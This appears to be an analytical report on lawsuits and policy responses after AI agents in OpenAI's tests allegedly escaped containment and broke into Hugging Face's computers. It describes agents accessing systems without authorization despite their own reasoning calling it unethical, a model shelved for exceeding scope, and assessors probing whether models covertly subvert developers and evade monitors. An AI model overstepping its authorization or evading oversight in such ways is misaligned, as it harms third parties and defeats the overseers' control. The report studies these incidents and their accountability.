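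Combining the subjects also carries a risk for the states. OpenAI could argue, as it did in Musk's case, that talk of rogue AI would distract jurors from the claims they have to decide. A judge might agree that an attack on another technology company has little bearing on whether ChatGPT is suitable for a 13-year-old. Iowa is better protected against this objection because it has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Evidence about the attack would be directly relevant to that count, even if the judge excluded it from the argument about children.

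### LASST and the computer-crime law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first suit devoted to the attack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, one day after Florida filed its motion. Constantin cites a CNBC report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

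LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. That law lets the computer's owner sue, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Violating another statute can make a practice unlawful, so LASST can use the computer-crime law indirectly.

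LASST still has to show that it lost something. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and others about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court decided that an organization can sue under this law if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission. But the association had spent at least 200 hours, and time spent only on preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. OpenAI can also argue that explaining AI incidents to regulators is part of LASST's normal work.

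LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face, the company most directly harmed, "the obvious potential plaintiff" but said there were "structural reasons" for its inaction. He thought somebody else should bring the case because a court might otherwise never decide who was responsible.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

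For example, a shop tells an AI agent to find out why a delivery is late, and the agent breaks into the supplier's computer to look at the schedule. If the supplier sues, the section prevents the shop from arguing that the agent acted alone and nobody at the shop chose to break in. The section leaves other defenses in place, so the shop can still argue that the break-in did not cause the supplier's loss, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

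The section may help LASST less than it would have helped Hugging Face, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and LASST's harm is the staff time it spent after the attack. The section also only removes a defense, so LASST must still show under the computer-crime law that OpenAI acted knowingly. A company that says it did not know is denying part of that claim, not blaming the AI.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed the computers. LASST cites an independent report by METR, in which some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Courts often treat an employer as knowing what a human employee knows, if it is relevant to the job. Whether they will do the same for an AI agent is unsettled, and a judge may be reluctant to treat model-generated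 text as knowledge.

The other answer is that OpenAI's staff knew or were willfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. LASST's dates make this plausible. It alleges that agents had reached the internet by May 26, and that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. LASST also says OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. OpenAI will have trouble describing the attack as a surprise if it understood on July 5 what the agents had done, but if it thought it had fixed the problem, restarting was careless at worst.

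LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through its agents. It is not seeking damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not give it. Whitmer told Axios he hoped the injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. One weakness of the proposed order is the word "knowingly", which also appears in the computer-crime law. OpenAI could argue that a future escape did not violate the order because its staff neither intended nor noticed it. That argument would become weaker with each escape, because OpenAI would have more reason to expect another.

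OpenAI called the attack "a serious incident" and said it had taken several actions in response, but it called the lawsuit "completely without merit". By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether LASST could proceed.

At least one copyright suit uses the same computer-crime law, but not to argue about loss of control. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) lists that law among 11 claims that three authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2025. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that tracks such cases, describes the suit as a class action over articles, essays and other written works. Newer copyright suits also concern only the use of copyrighted material. In November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors sued the companies behind Grok for allegedly training it on pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

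No copyright case appears to include a loss-of-control claim. Authors allege that a company deliberately copied their books, so claiming that it had lost control of its AI would hardly help them. A copyright case could involve loss of control if an agent got past a newspaper's paywall on its own initiative and copied the articles. Section 1714.46 would then prevent the developer from blaming the agent.

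### California's suit

California began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued on November 16, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). It named the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Because the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing on behalf of the public, the state avoids LASST's difficulty with standing.

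The state makes two main claims under the Unfair Competition Law: that OpenAI endangered the public and that it misled people about its precautions. OpenAI had told people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. California says OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments, tested models in an environment they could escape, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing.

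The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of many people. A traditional example is a factory whose smoke drifts over a town. California argues that OpenAI's tests similarly endanger anyone with a computer on the internet, and that businesses and governments should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments. OpenAI can reply that the July attack hit one company and is over, and that most internet users were not harmed. The later discoveries help the state because they suggest a continuing danger.

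Courts disagree about how far public nuisance should extend. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, saying that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a legal product. California's courts have been more receptive, and held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint in homes. OpenAI's agents allegedly broke into other people's computers, which is closer to a traditional nuisance than selling a product is.

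California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a badly secured environment. It avoids describing the attack as the work of an AI with a will of its own, and says public discussion has "evoked science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems. This is a sensible legal strategy, because the more mysterious the agents seem, the easier it is for OpenAI to say that nobody could have prevented what they did. If the attack was the predictable result of poor security, the case resembles many others about careless companies.

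California still raises catastrophic risk. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and it mentions the prospect of models that build their own successors. But it uses the warning to show why safeguards are urgent, and it can win without proving that the employees were right.

OpenAI's ignorance of the attack helps it deny that it acted knowingly in the LASST case, but hurts it in the California case because it suggests that its monitoring failed for days while hundreds of agents attacked another company. OpenAI can consistently say in both cases that it did not know, but a judge or jury that believes it may think worse of its oversight.

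OpenAI answered California more fully than it answered LASST. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement to CNBC in which the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organizations concerned and strengthened its safeguards. The company also complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. OpenAI and the state disagree about whether the company cooperated with the investigation.

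The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic has disclosed that its own models took unauthorized actions on real websites. It may matter to a judge deciding how severe a remedy should be, but it is a weaker defense to the claims themselves. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case in which tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Hardly any other tugs carried such radios, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

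In early December the case was less than three weeks old and had no reported ruling. It was filed too late to have prompted the safeguards OpenAI announced between July and September, though the state's investigation may have added to the pressure. Its effect on OpenAI will depend mostly on what a court or settlement requires.

### Counting the violations

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the total is

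80 × $2,500 = $200,000

for each defendant, or $400,000 for both. That would not worry a company of OpenAI's size. One violation of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, can cost more than twice as much.

The Unfair Competition Law doesn't define a violation, however, and judges have considerable freedom in how they count. The incidents themselves may not even be the right unit. Some of the 80 may have hurt nobody outside OpenAI, in which case a judge might disregard them. A judge could also count something more numerous:

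| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss-of-control incident | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each person who received a misleading statement about safety | 1 million (an invented figure) | $2.5 billion |

Counting agents seems rather artificial, because the 700 agents in one attack resulted from the same few decisions by OpenAI. Counting misleading statements has better support. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the deceptive communications and charged $1,250 for each. If California can show how many customers received false assurances about OpenAI's testing, its deception claim could be worth far more than its claim about the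 attacks.

The $2,500 per violation is a maximum, so many violations do not automatically lead to a large penalty. Judges consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and how much the defendant can afford. A judge who thought $2.5 billion excessive could reduce the amount for each violation.

An injunction would probably affect OpenAI more than any penalty near the low end of this range. The company can pay $400,000 and continue testing. Under an injunction, it might have to keep certain safeguards on during experiments, watch agents continuously or stop a test as soon as one escapes. If it disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt and impose further penalties. Unlike product liability law, an injunction would also apply to models that OpenAI had not released.

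The nuisance claim could be expensive as well. A court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to remove the danger at its own expense. In the lead-paint case, a judge in 2014 ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. They settled for $305 million in 2019, after an appeals court narrowed the order. The remedy for a dangerous testing program is less obvious, but a court could require OpenAI to pay for better containment or outside inspectors.

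Judges would need help to supervise an order of this kind. Few know what makes a test environment secure, and the technology changes faster than a court can revise its instructions, so a strict requirement could become useless within months. Meta's settlement with the states offers one solution, an independent auditor who checks compliance. But a court would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable, a question companies and legislators have not settled.

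Weil proposes making a company pay for the catastrophe that a smaller accident shows it has risked, but neither suit would do this. LASST can't recover damages, and California's penalties depend on the number of violations rather than the size of the danger. Even if the Hugging Face attack revealed a real chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the penalties would be higher only if a judge considered that danger in deciding how serious each violation was.

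### Asking a court to prevent a catastrophe

Four nonprofits have asked a court to consider future catastrophe directly. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, which announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), and Heat Initiative, an online child-safety group. Their lawyers include Whitmer and Jason Harrow, whose firm also represents LASST.

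Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and several smaller incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. It then cites the companies' own predictions, including Altman's 2015 warning about the end of humanity, Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement in a filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The nonprofits agree with these predictions, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

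Citing a chief executive's own warnings is a clever use of the catastrophic-risk argument. A company can usually dispute an opposing expert's claims about its product, but here it would have to explain why its own chief executive was mistaken. It could answer that its leaders' warnings were opinions about an uncertain future, meant to encourage precautions. It might add that stopping five American companies would leave everyone else free to build the same systems.

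The legal basis is weaker than in the other cases. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits list five practices they call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No California statute specifically forbids a company to build superintelligence, as one does for breaking into a computer, so the nonprofits will have to show that building it violates some more general rule or is unfair. California judges can also decline an unfair-competition case if it would require them to make complex economic policy, and deciding whether a whole industry may continue is a very clear example of that. No defendant had filed a response by November 13.

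Courts have dealt with fears of global catastrophe before. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed, finding that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. The nonprofits have better evidence than those plaintiffs. The scientists who built the collider said it was safe, whereas AI companies say their technology could be catastrophic, and agents have already escaped from OpenAI's tests. But most incidents so far have been break-ins, and showing that these could lead to human extinction requires a much longer argument.

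A court can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping mining waste with asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby cities. Nobody could prove that the fibers in the water had made anyone ill or that they would. The appeals court still found the potential danger serious enough to require the company to stop the pollution, but it allowed a reasonable time to do so and refused to close the plant at once. The case is only a partial guide to AI because the judges had a pollution statute to apply and the fibers were already in the water. Still, it suggests that a judge who took the danger from AI seriously would be more likely to order precautions than to halt development.

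Courts can therefore already hear some parts of the catastrophic-risk argument. They can decide whether agents broke into a computer, whether the company should have prevented it, and whether it told the truth about its safeguards. They can also consider whether similar attacks are likely to recur, because injunctions are meant to prevent future harm. The nonprofits' broader claim, that the companies must stop because a later model may kill everyone, still lacks an accepted legal basis and a reliable way to estimate the danger. California's case could supply some of the missing evidence. If the state proves that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents and continued testing them without adequate safeguards, the next plaintiff can cite trial findings as well as warnings from chief executives.

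## What changed safety spending, staffing and release decisions

The lawsuits over loss of control came too late to explain most of what AI companies spend on safety or which models they have held back. Child-safety and copyright lawsuits are old enough to have had an effect, but any effect on spending is hard to trace because none of the leading companies regularly publishes a safety budget. Decisions to delay or restrict a model are easier to examine because companies usually announce them and give a reason.

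### What counts as safety spending

Suppose an AI company spends $120 million reviewing users' conversations, $200 million guarding its models against thieves, $60 million studying whether models obey instructions, and $20 million complying with laws such as SB 53. It could honestly report a safety budget of $400 million if it counted all four, or $60 million if it counted only the research. A lawsuit that led it to spend another $40 million on new moderators would raise the larger figure by 10% and leave the smaller one unchanged.

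Much of this work also helps the company make money. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into products people would pay for. Security protects trade secrets as well as the public. OpenAI uses a lot of computing power to monitor GPT-6 Astra, and an accountant could reasonably count that as either a safety expense or a cost of selling the model.

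Staff numbers are becoming a less useful measure of safety work too. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company could therefore employ fewer safety researchers and still do more safety research. Anthropic also warned that misbehaving models could undermine this research, so doing more of it would not necessarily make its models safer.

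### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. OpenAI justified this by saying such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Authors had begun suing the company over copyright, but no copyright suit called for this kind of research.

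The promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips at the time, the team would have been due 20,000. If the company later had a million chips, those 20,000 would be only 2% of the total.

The team apparently never received even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining researchers to other groups.

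After senators asked about the promise that summer, Altman said OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing power to "safety efforts across the entire company". This wording is much looser, because OpenAI could satisfy it by using more computing power for moderation or security without giving any more to researchers who study control.

OpenAI made the promise because of fears about catastrophe, but those fears were not enough to make the company keep it. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cited the broken promise as evidence of deception. If they win, the company may be penalized for breaking it, although the team has been gone for more than two years.

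### Safety teams and their influence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the risks of very advanced AI had left. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in another reorganization in August 2026. The team had tested whether models could help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and other groups took over this work. OpenAI had hired the team's leader from Anthropic five months earlier.

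Neither the lawsuits nor catastrophic-risk arguments seem to explain the reorganization. OpenAI was restructuring before a planned sale of shares, and the lawsuits over teenagers gave it no reason to break up a team that studied biological weapons. The reorganization may not have reduced testing, and OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating two weeks after the report.

Safety researchers can still put pressure on a company because few people can replace them. Maria Curi's Axios newsletter *AI's rebellion phase* (2026) describes a small group of elite researchers with "extraordinary influence" inside OpenAI and other leading companies. They challenge executives in public, and any deal between the companies or with the government has to be acceptable to them. Losing its best researchers could delay a company's next model, which is a different threat from the money a lawsuit can cost it.

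That influence has limits. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### What Anthropic told investors

Legal pressure partly shaped Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, because investors can sue over risks that a company hides. According to Nolan, about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks. These include systems that "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and people who misuse Anthropic's models to create malware, attack infrastructure or cause even greater harm with biology.

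Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the filing less frank than this suggests. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company commits to embedded assessors but not to slowing down unilaterally. Warnings protect Anthropic from shareholder suits, but too much talk of expensive precautions might put investors off.

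Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom to pay for precautions. The company tells prospective shareholders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A shareholder who complained that safety tests had reduced profits would therefore have a weak case. But the directors decide how much weight each interest gets, and the duty does not set a minimum budget for safety.

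US accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. They don't allow a reserve for a catastrophe that might never happen. A copyright settlement therefore appears in the accounts as a sum of money, while the risk of an AI takeover appears only as a warning. This makes the lawsuit easier for a finance department to notice, regardless of which danger is greater.

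### How much the settlement cost

The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement was a substantial expense for Anthropic at the time. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. If Anthropic recorded the whole settlement that year, the settlement made up nearly a fifth of the remaining $8 billion.

Anthropic grew so fast that the $1.5 billion settlement soon mattered much less. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand in the prospectus and took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion every eight days. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, more than 500 times the settlement.

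The few public figures for safety spending are much smaller than the $1.5 billion settlement. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to organizations that would look for flaws in important software, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers in 2023.

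Public figures don't show whether Anthropic spent more on pirated books than on safety, because they omit most of the cost of its own researchers and computers. Suppose a company employs 200 safety researchers at $1 million each and gives them 3% of a $20 billion computing budget. It would spend $800 million a year on safety, which over two years is more than the settlement. The free use of Mythos is also hard to value, since it cost Anthropic less than a customer would pay.

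Even complete figures would not answer the main question. The settlement paid for past copying, not for safety research. Measuring a lawsuit's effect on safety spending would require comparing what the company had planned to spend before the suit with what it spent afterward.

### Insurance for AI companies

Insurance could connect lawsuits with catastrophic-risk arguments, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to demand precautions. But insurers have mostly tried to limit what they might have to pay. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although some people familiar with the policy put the figure lower. The *Bartz* settlement was five times the $300 million figure. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay future claims.

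The following month the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026, standard wording became available for insurers to exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general business policies. A small business that loses this cover has reason to be careful about using a chatbot, but its insurer then has no financial reason to check how safe the chatbot is.

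Insurers worry most about many losses at once. An insurer can pay when one company's chatbot gives one customer disastrous advice, but if thousands of companies use the same model and it fails the same way for all of them, they may all claim in the same week. Anthropic warns investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Insurers can use earlier cases to price the risk of a lawsuit over a teenager's death or copyright, but they have no earlier AI catastrophe on which to base a price. Private insurance is therefore more likely to strengthen precautions against harms that people already sue over.

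### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, so that they could repair software before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic said the model was dangerously good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

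No lawsuit explains this decision well. The best-known suits against Anthropic concerned books and song lyrics, and the Hugging Face attack happened three months later. Anthropic did have recent experience of misuse. The previous November, it had disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 targets.

OpenAI took a similar step a week later, limiting a model built for cybersecurity to vetted professionals. OpenAI may have been responding to the same danger, or following Anthropic. California's SB 53, in force by then, requires a company to follow its own safety framework, but Anthropic wrote that its framework had not required Anthropic's restriction.

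Business reasons may have played a part. Skeptics suggested that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model, and the announcement was good publicity for it. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards fit Anthropic's stated concern about catastrophic misuse, because a chip shortage would not have required them. Anthropic may also have feared lawsuits, since a company that sold a powerful hacking tool to criminals could face negligence claims. But the reason it gave was catastrophic misuse, and its conduct mostly fits that reason.

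### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is harder to attribute to one cause. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it did things users had not asked for or allowed (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

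This is the same kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, which had shown OpenAI what such a model could do. The news broke on September 28, the day Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from building models without independent guardrails, and a day before LASST sued over the attack. OpenAI had already made its decision by then, so neither filing is likely to have caused it.

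Fear of liability could still have influenced the decision. California was investigating the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI that month. The model had just failed the company's own test, and if OpenAI had released it anyway and it had then broken into somebody's computer, the test result would have been very strong evidence of negligence. But this legal risk depended on a test that people worried about loss of control had wanted. Without the test, OpenAI might have released the model and could then have said that it had no warning.

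Anthropic later slowed down too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) links to a report that the company had delayed its next major training run until at least January 2027. Anthropic also began making its staff wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research. No state had sued Anthropic over its agents, although it too had disclosed unauthorized actions by its models. Two companies with different legal problems became more cautious within a few months, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than any one lawsuit.

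OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Shelving the earlier model seems to have delayed OpenAI by only weeks, but the company still gave up a planned release because of how a model behaved in a test.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

Concern about minors has also kept a product off the market. In October 2025 Altman said verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. OpenAI postponed the feature, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, which could have given them access to the explicit chats.

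By then eight families or injured users, including the Raines, had sued OpenAI in the coordinated cases, and *Garcia* involved sexualized conversations with a 14-year-old. OpenAI's lawyers could easily have foreseen another lawsuit. But the company said it wanted to study the long-term effects first, and the Financial Times reported that staff and investors had also objected. California's law on companion chatbots had taken effect in January, the same month that Grok's sexualized images caused an international scandal.

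OpenAI's rival xAI already offered flirtatious companions, so the industry had not decided that such products were too risky. Lawsuits probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to put its feature on hold, because it faced more of them over chatbot conversations than xAI did, but it is less clear that they were decisive. OpenAI also continued to release stronger models while the feature was on hold.

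### Embedded assessors and the California suit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI for endangering the public with its testing. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would examine its safety work from the inside. The shared date alone does not show that the suit forced OpenAI to let them in, or that OpenAI timed the announcement to soften news of the suit.

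The plan predated the suit by at least two months. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise also followed public alarm over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles for the work that OpenAI published on September 22. One of the four groups, Transluce, dated its announcement November 13, three days before the suit.

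The argument for embedded assessors came from people worried about loss of control. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A model could also escape inside the company, or corrupt the training of its successor, long before any customer used it.

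OpenAI also faced political pressure. On September 9, three days before Altman's promise, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI saying the company might have limited an independent audit of the attack. The letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI gave the auditors data on only one week of the operation. Promising much wider access was an obvious way to answer that accusation.

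OpenAI gave another reason for the program, presenting it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 29. As Mowshowitz points out, it did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Altman made that promise 17 days before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused it. The accord may have helped OpenAI choose a narrower version of what he promised, since it calls for an independent outsider to check a company's monitoring but does not require that the outsider have the same access as an employee.

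California's investigation may have had some influence, because it began after the attack and OpenAI knew that a suit might follow. But Anthropic made its pledge first, without facing such a suit. The attack and the competition between the two companies explain the promise better than the threat of litigation does, and the suit came too late to have caused the program.

### What the assessors may see and publish

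The four groups have different tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some |
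| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on internal models |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are in some respects better than those outside assessors had before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of earlier contracts, which required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing research. Apollo can now publish unfavorable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding looks bad, and Apollo can explain how the removal affected its conclusions.

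However, some companies had already given similar access months before the Hugging Face attack and California's suit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the restrictions. Transluce's staff can study at least one internal model and read its reasoning, but OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. The public will not see Transluce's results on the internal model, even if they show that the model was deceiving its developers.

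Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. These limits matter because an outsider may not know which document to request until an employee mentions it. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

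OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This is a fair defense of starting with a pilot, and Transluce says it and OpenAI plan to follow up with broader access in early 2027. But when Altman described the access in September, he did not call it a distant goal.

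The dispute grew in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and said the two sides were still talking.

If Meinke is right, Apollo could not do most of what it had planned. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Data from part of one training run might help answer the first question, but it would provide almost no evidence about how models behave when employees use them.

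OpenAI let outsiders in without a court order because of concern about catastrophe, a public embarrassment and a rival's pledge. But those pressures gave the outsiders no way to insist on the access Altman had described. A court order or settlement in the California case could require an outside inspector and specify what the inspector must see, and OpenAI could not then narrow those terms on its own.

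### Paul Christiano's seat

A legal agreement had already given one person worried about catastrophe authority at OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a corporation that could raise money more easily. It needed to persuade the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to oppose the plan. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the restructuring.

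The concession the group considers most important requires directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission, ensuring that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. A director who wanted to release a dangerous model could not justify it by pointing to shareholders' profits, but could still argue that the release would serve the mission, for example by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival.

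The agreement with California also required a new director who would sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. Paul Christiano took the seat. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, later worked on AI safety for the US government, and had warned for years that AI might take control from people.

Neither kind of pressure would have been enough alone. Researchers had given similar warnings for years without getting an independent seat of this kind. The attorneys general had the power to demand one, but the agreement did not require OpenAI to choose someone who feared an AI takeover. The seat existed because of legal pressure, and concern about catastrophe helps explain why Christiano was chosen to fill it. California obtained the seat through an investigation and negotiation, not a lawsuit, and the other directors can outvote Christiano.

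## Whether litigation exposes or hides safety information

Outside assessors see only what an AI company agrees to show them, but a court can order the company to hand over records it would rather keep private. Supporters of the lawsuits therefore expect litigation to reveal more about safety than any framework a company writes for itself. Skeptics expect companies to respond by writing less down, settling confidentially and telling outsiders less.

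### How documents reach the public

Most of what a company hands over in discovery stays private. A protective order usually lets both sides mark documents as confidential and limits their use to that case. A document normally becomes public when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing or shows it to a jury, though the company can ask the judge to seal it. Meta made a broad sealing request in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Judge Chhabria refused it in January 2025, writing that it was "designed to avoid negative publicity" and not to protect business secrets.

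A case that settles early may therefore reveal very little. A great deal came out in *Musk v. OpenAI* because it went to trial. KTVU's *Live updates* describes three weeks in which Altman, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified about their emails and texts and Brockman's private journal.

### What the lawsuits revealed

These are some of the facts about safety and training data that came out in court papers or testimony.

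| Case | What became public | Document | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Altman told a colleague, falsely in her view, that OpenAI's lawyers had let a new model skip the internal safety board | Video deposition of Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer | Mostly not |
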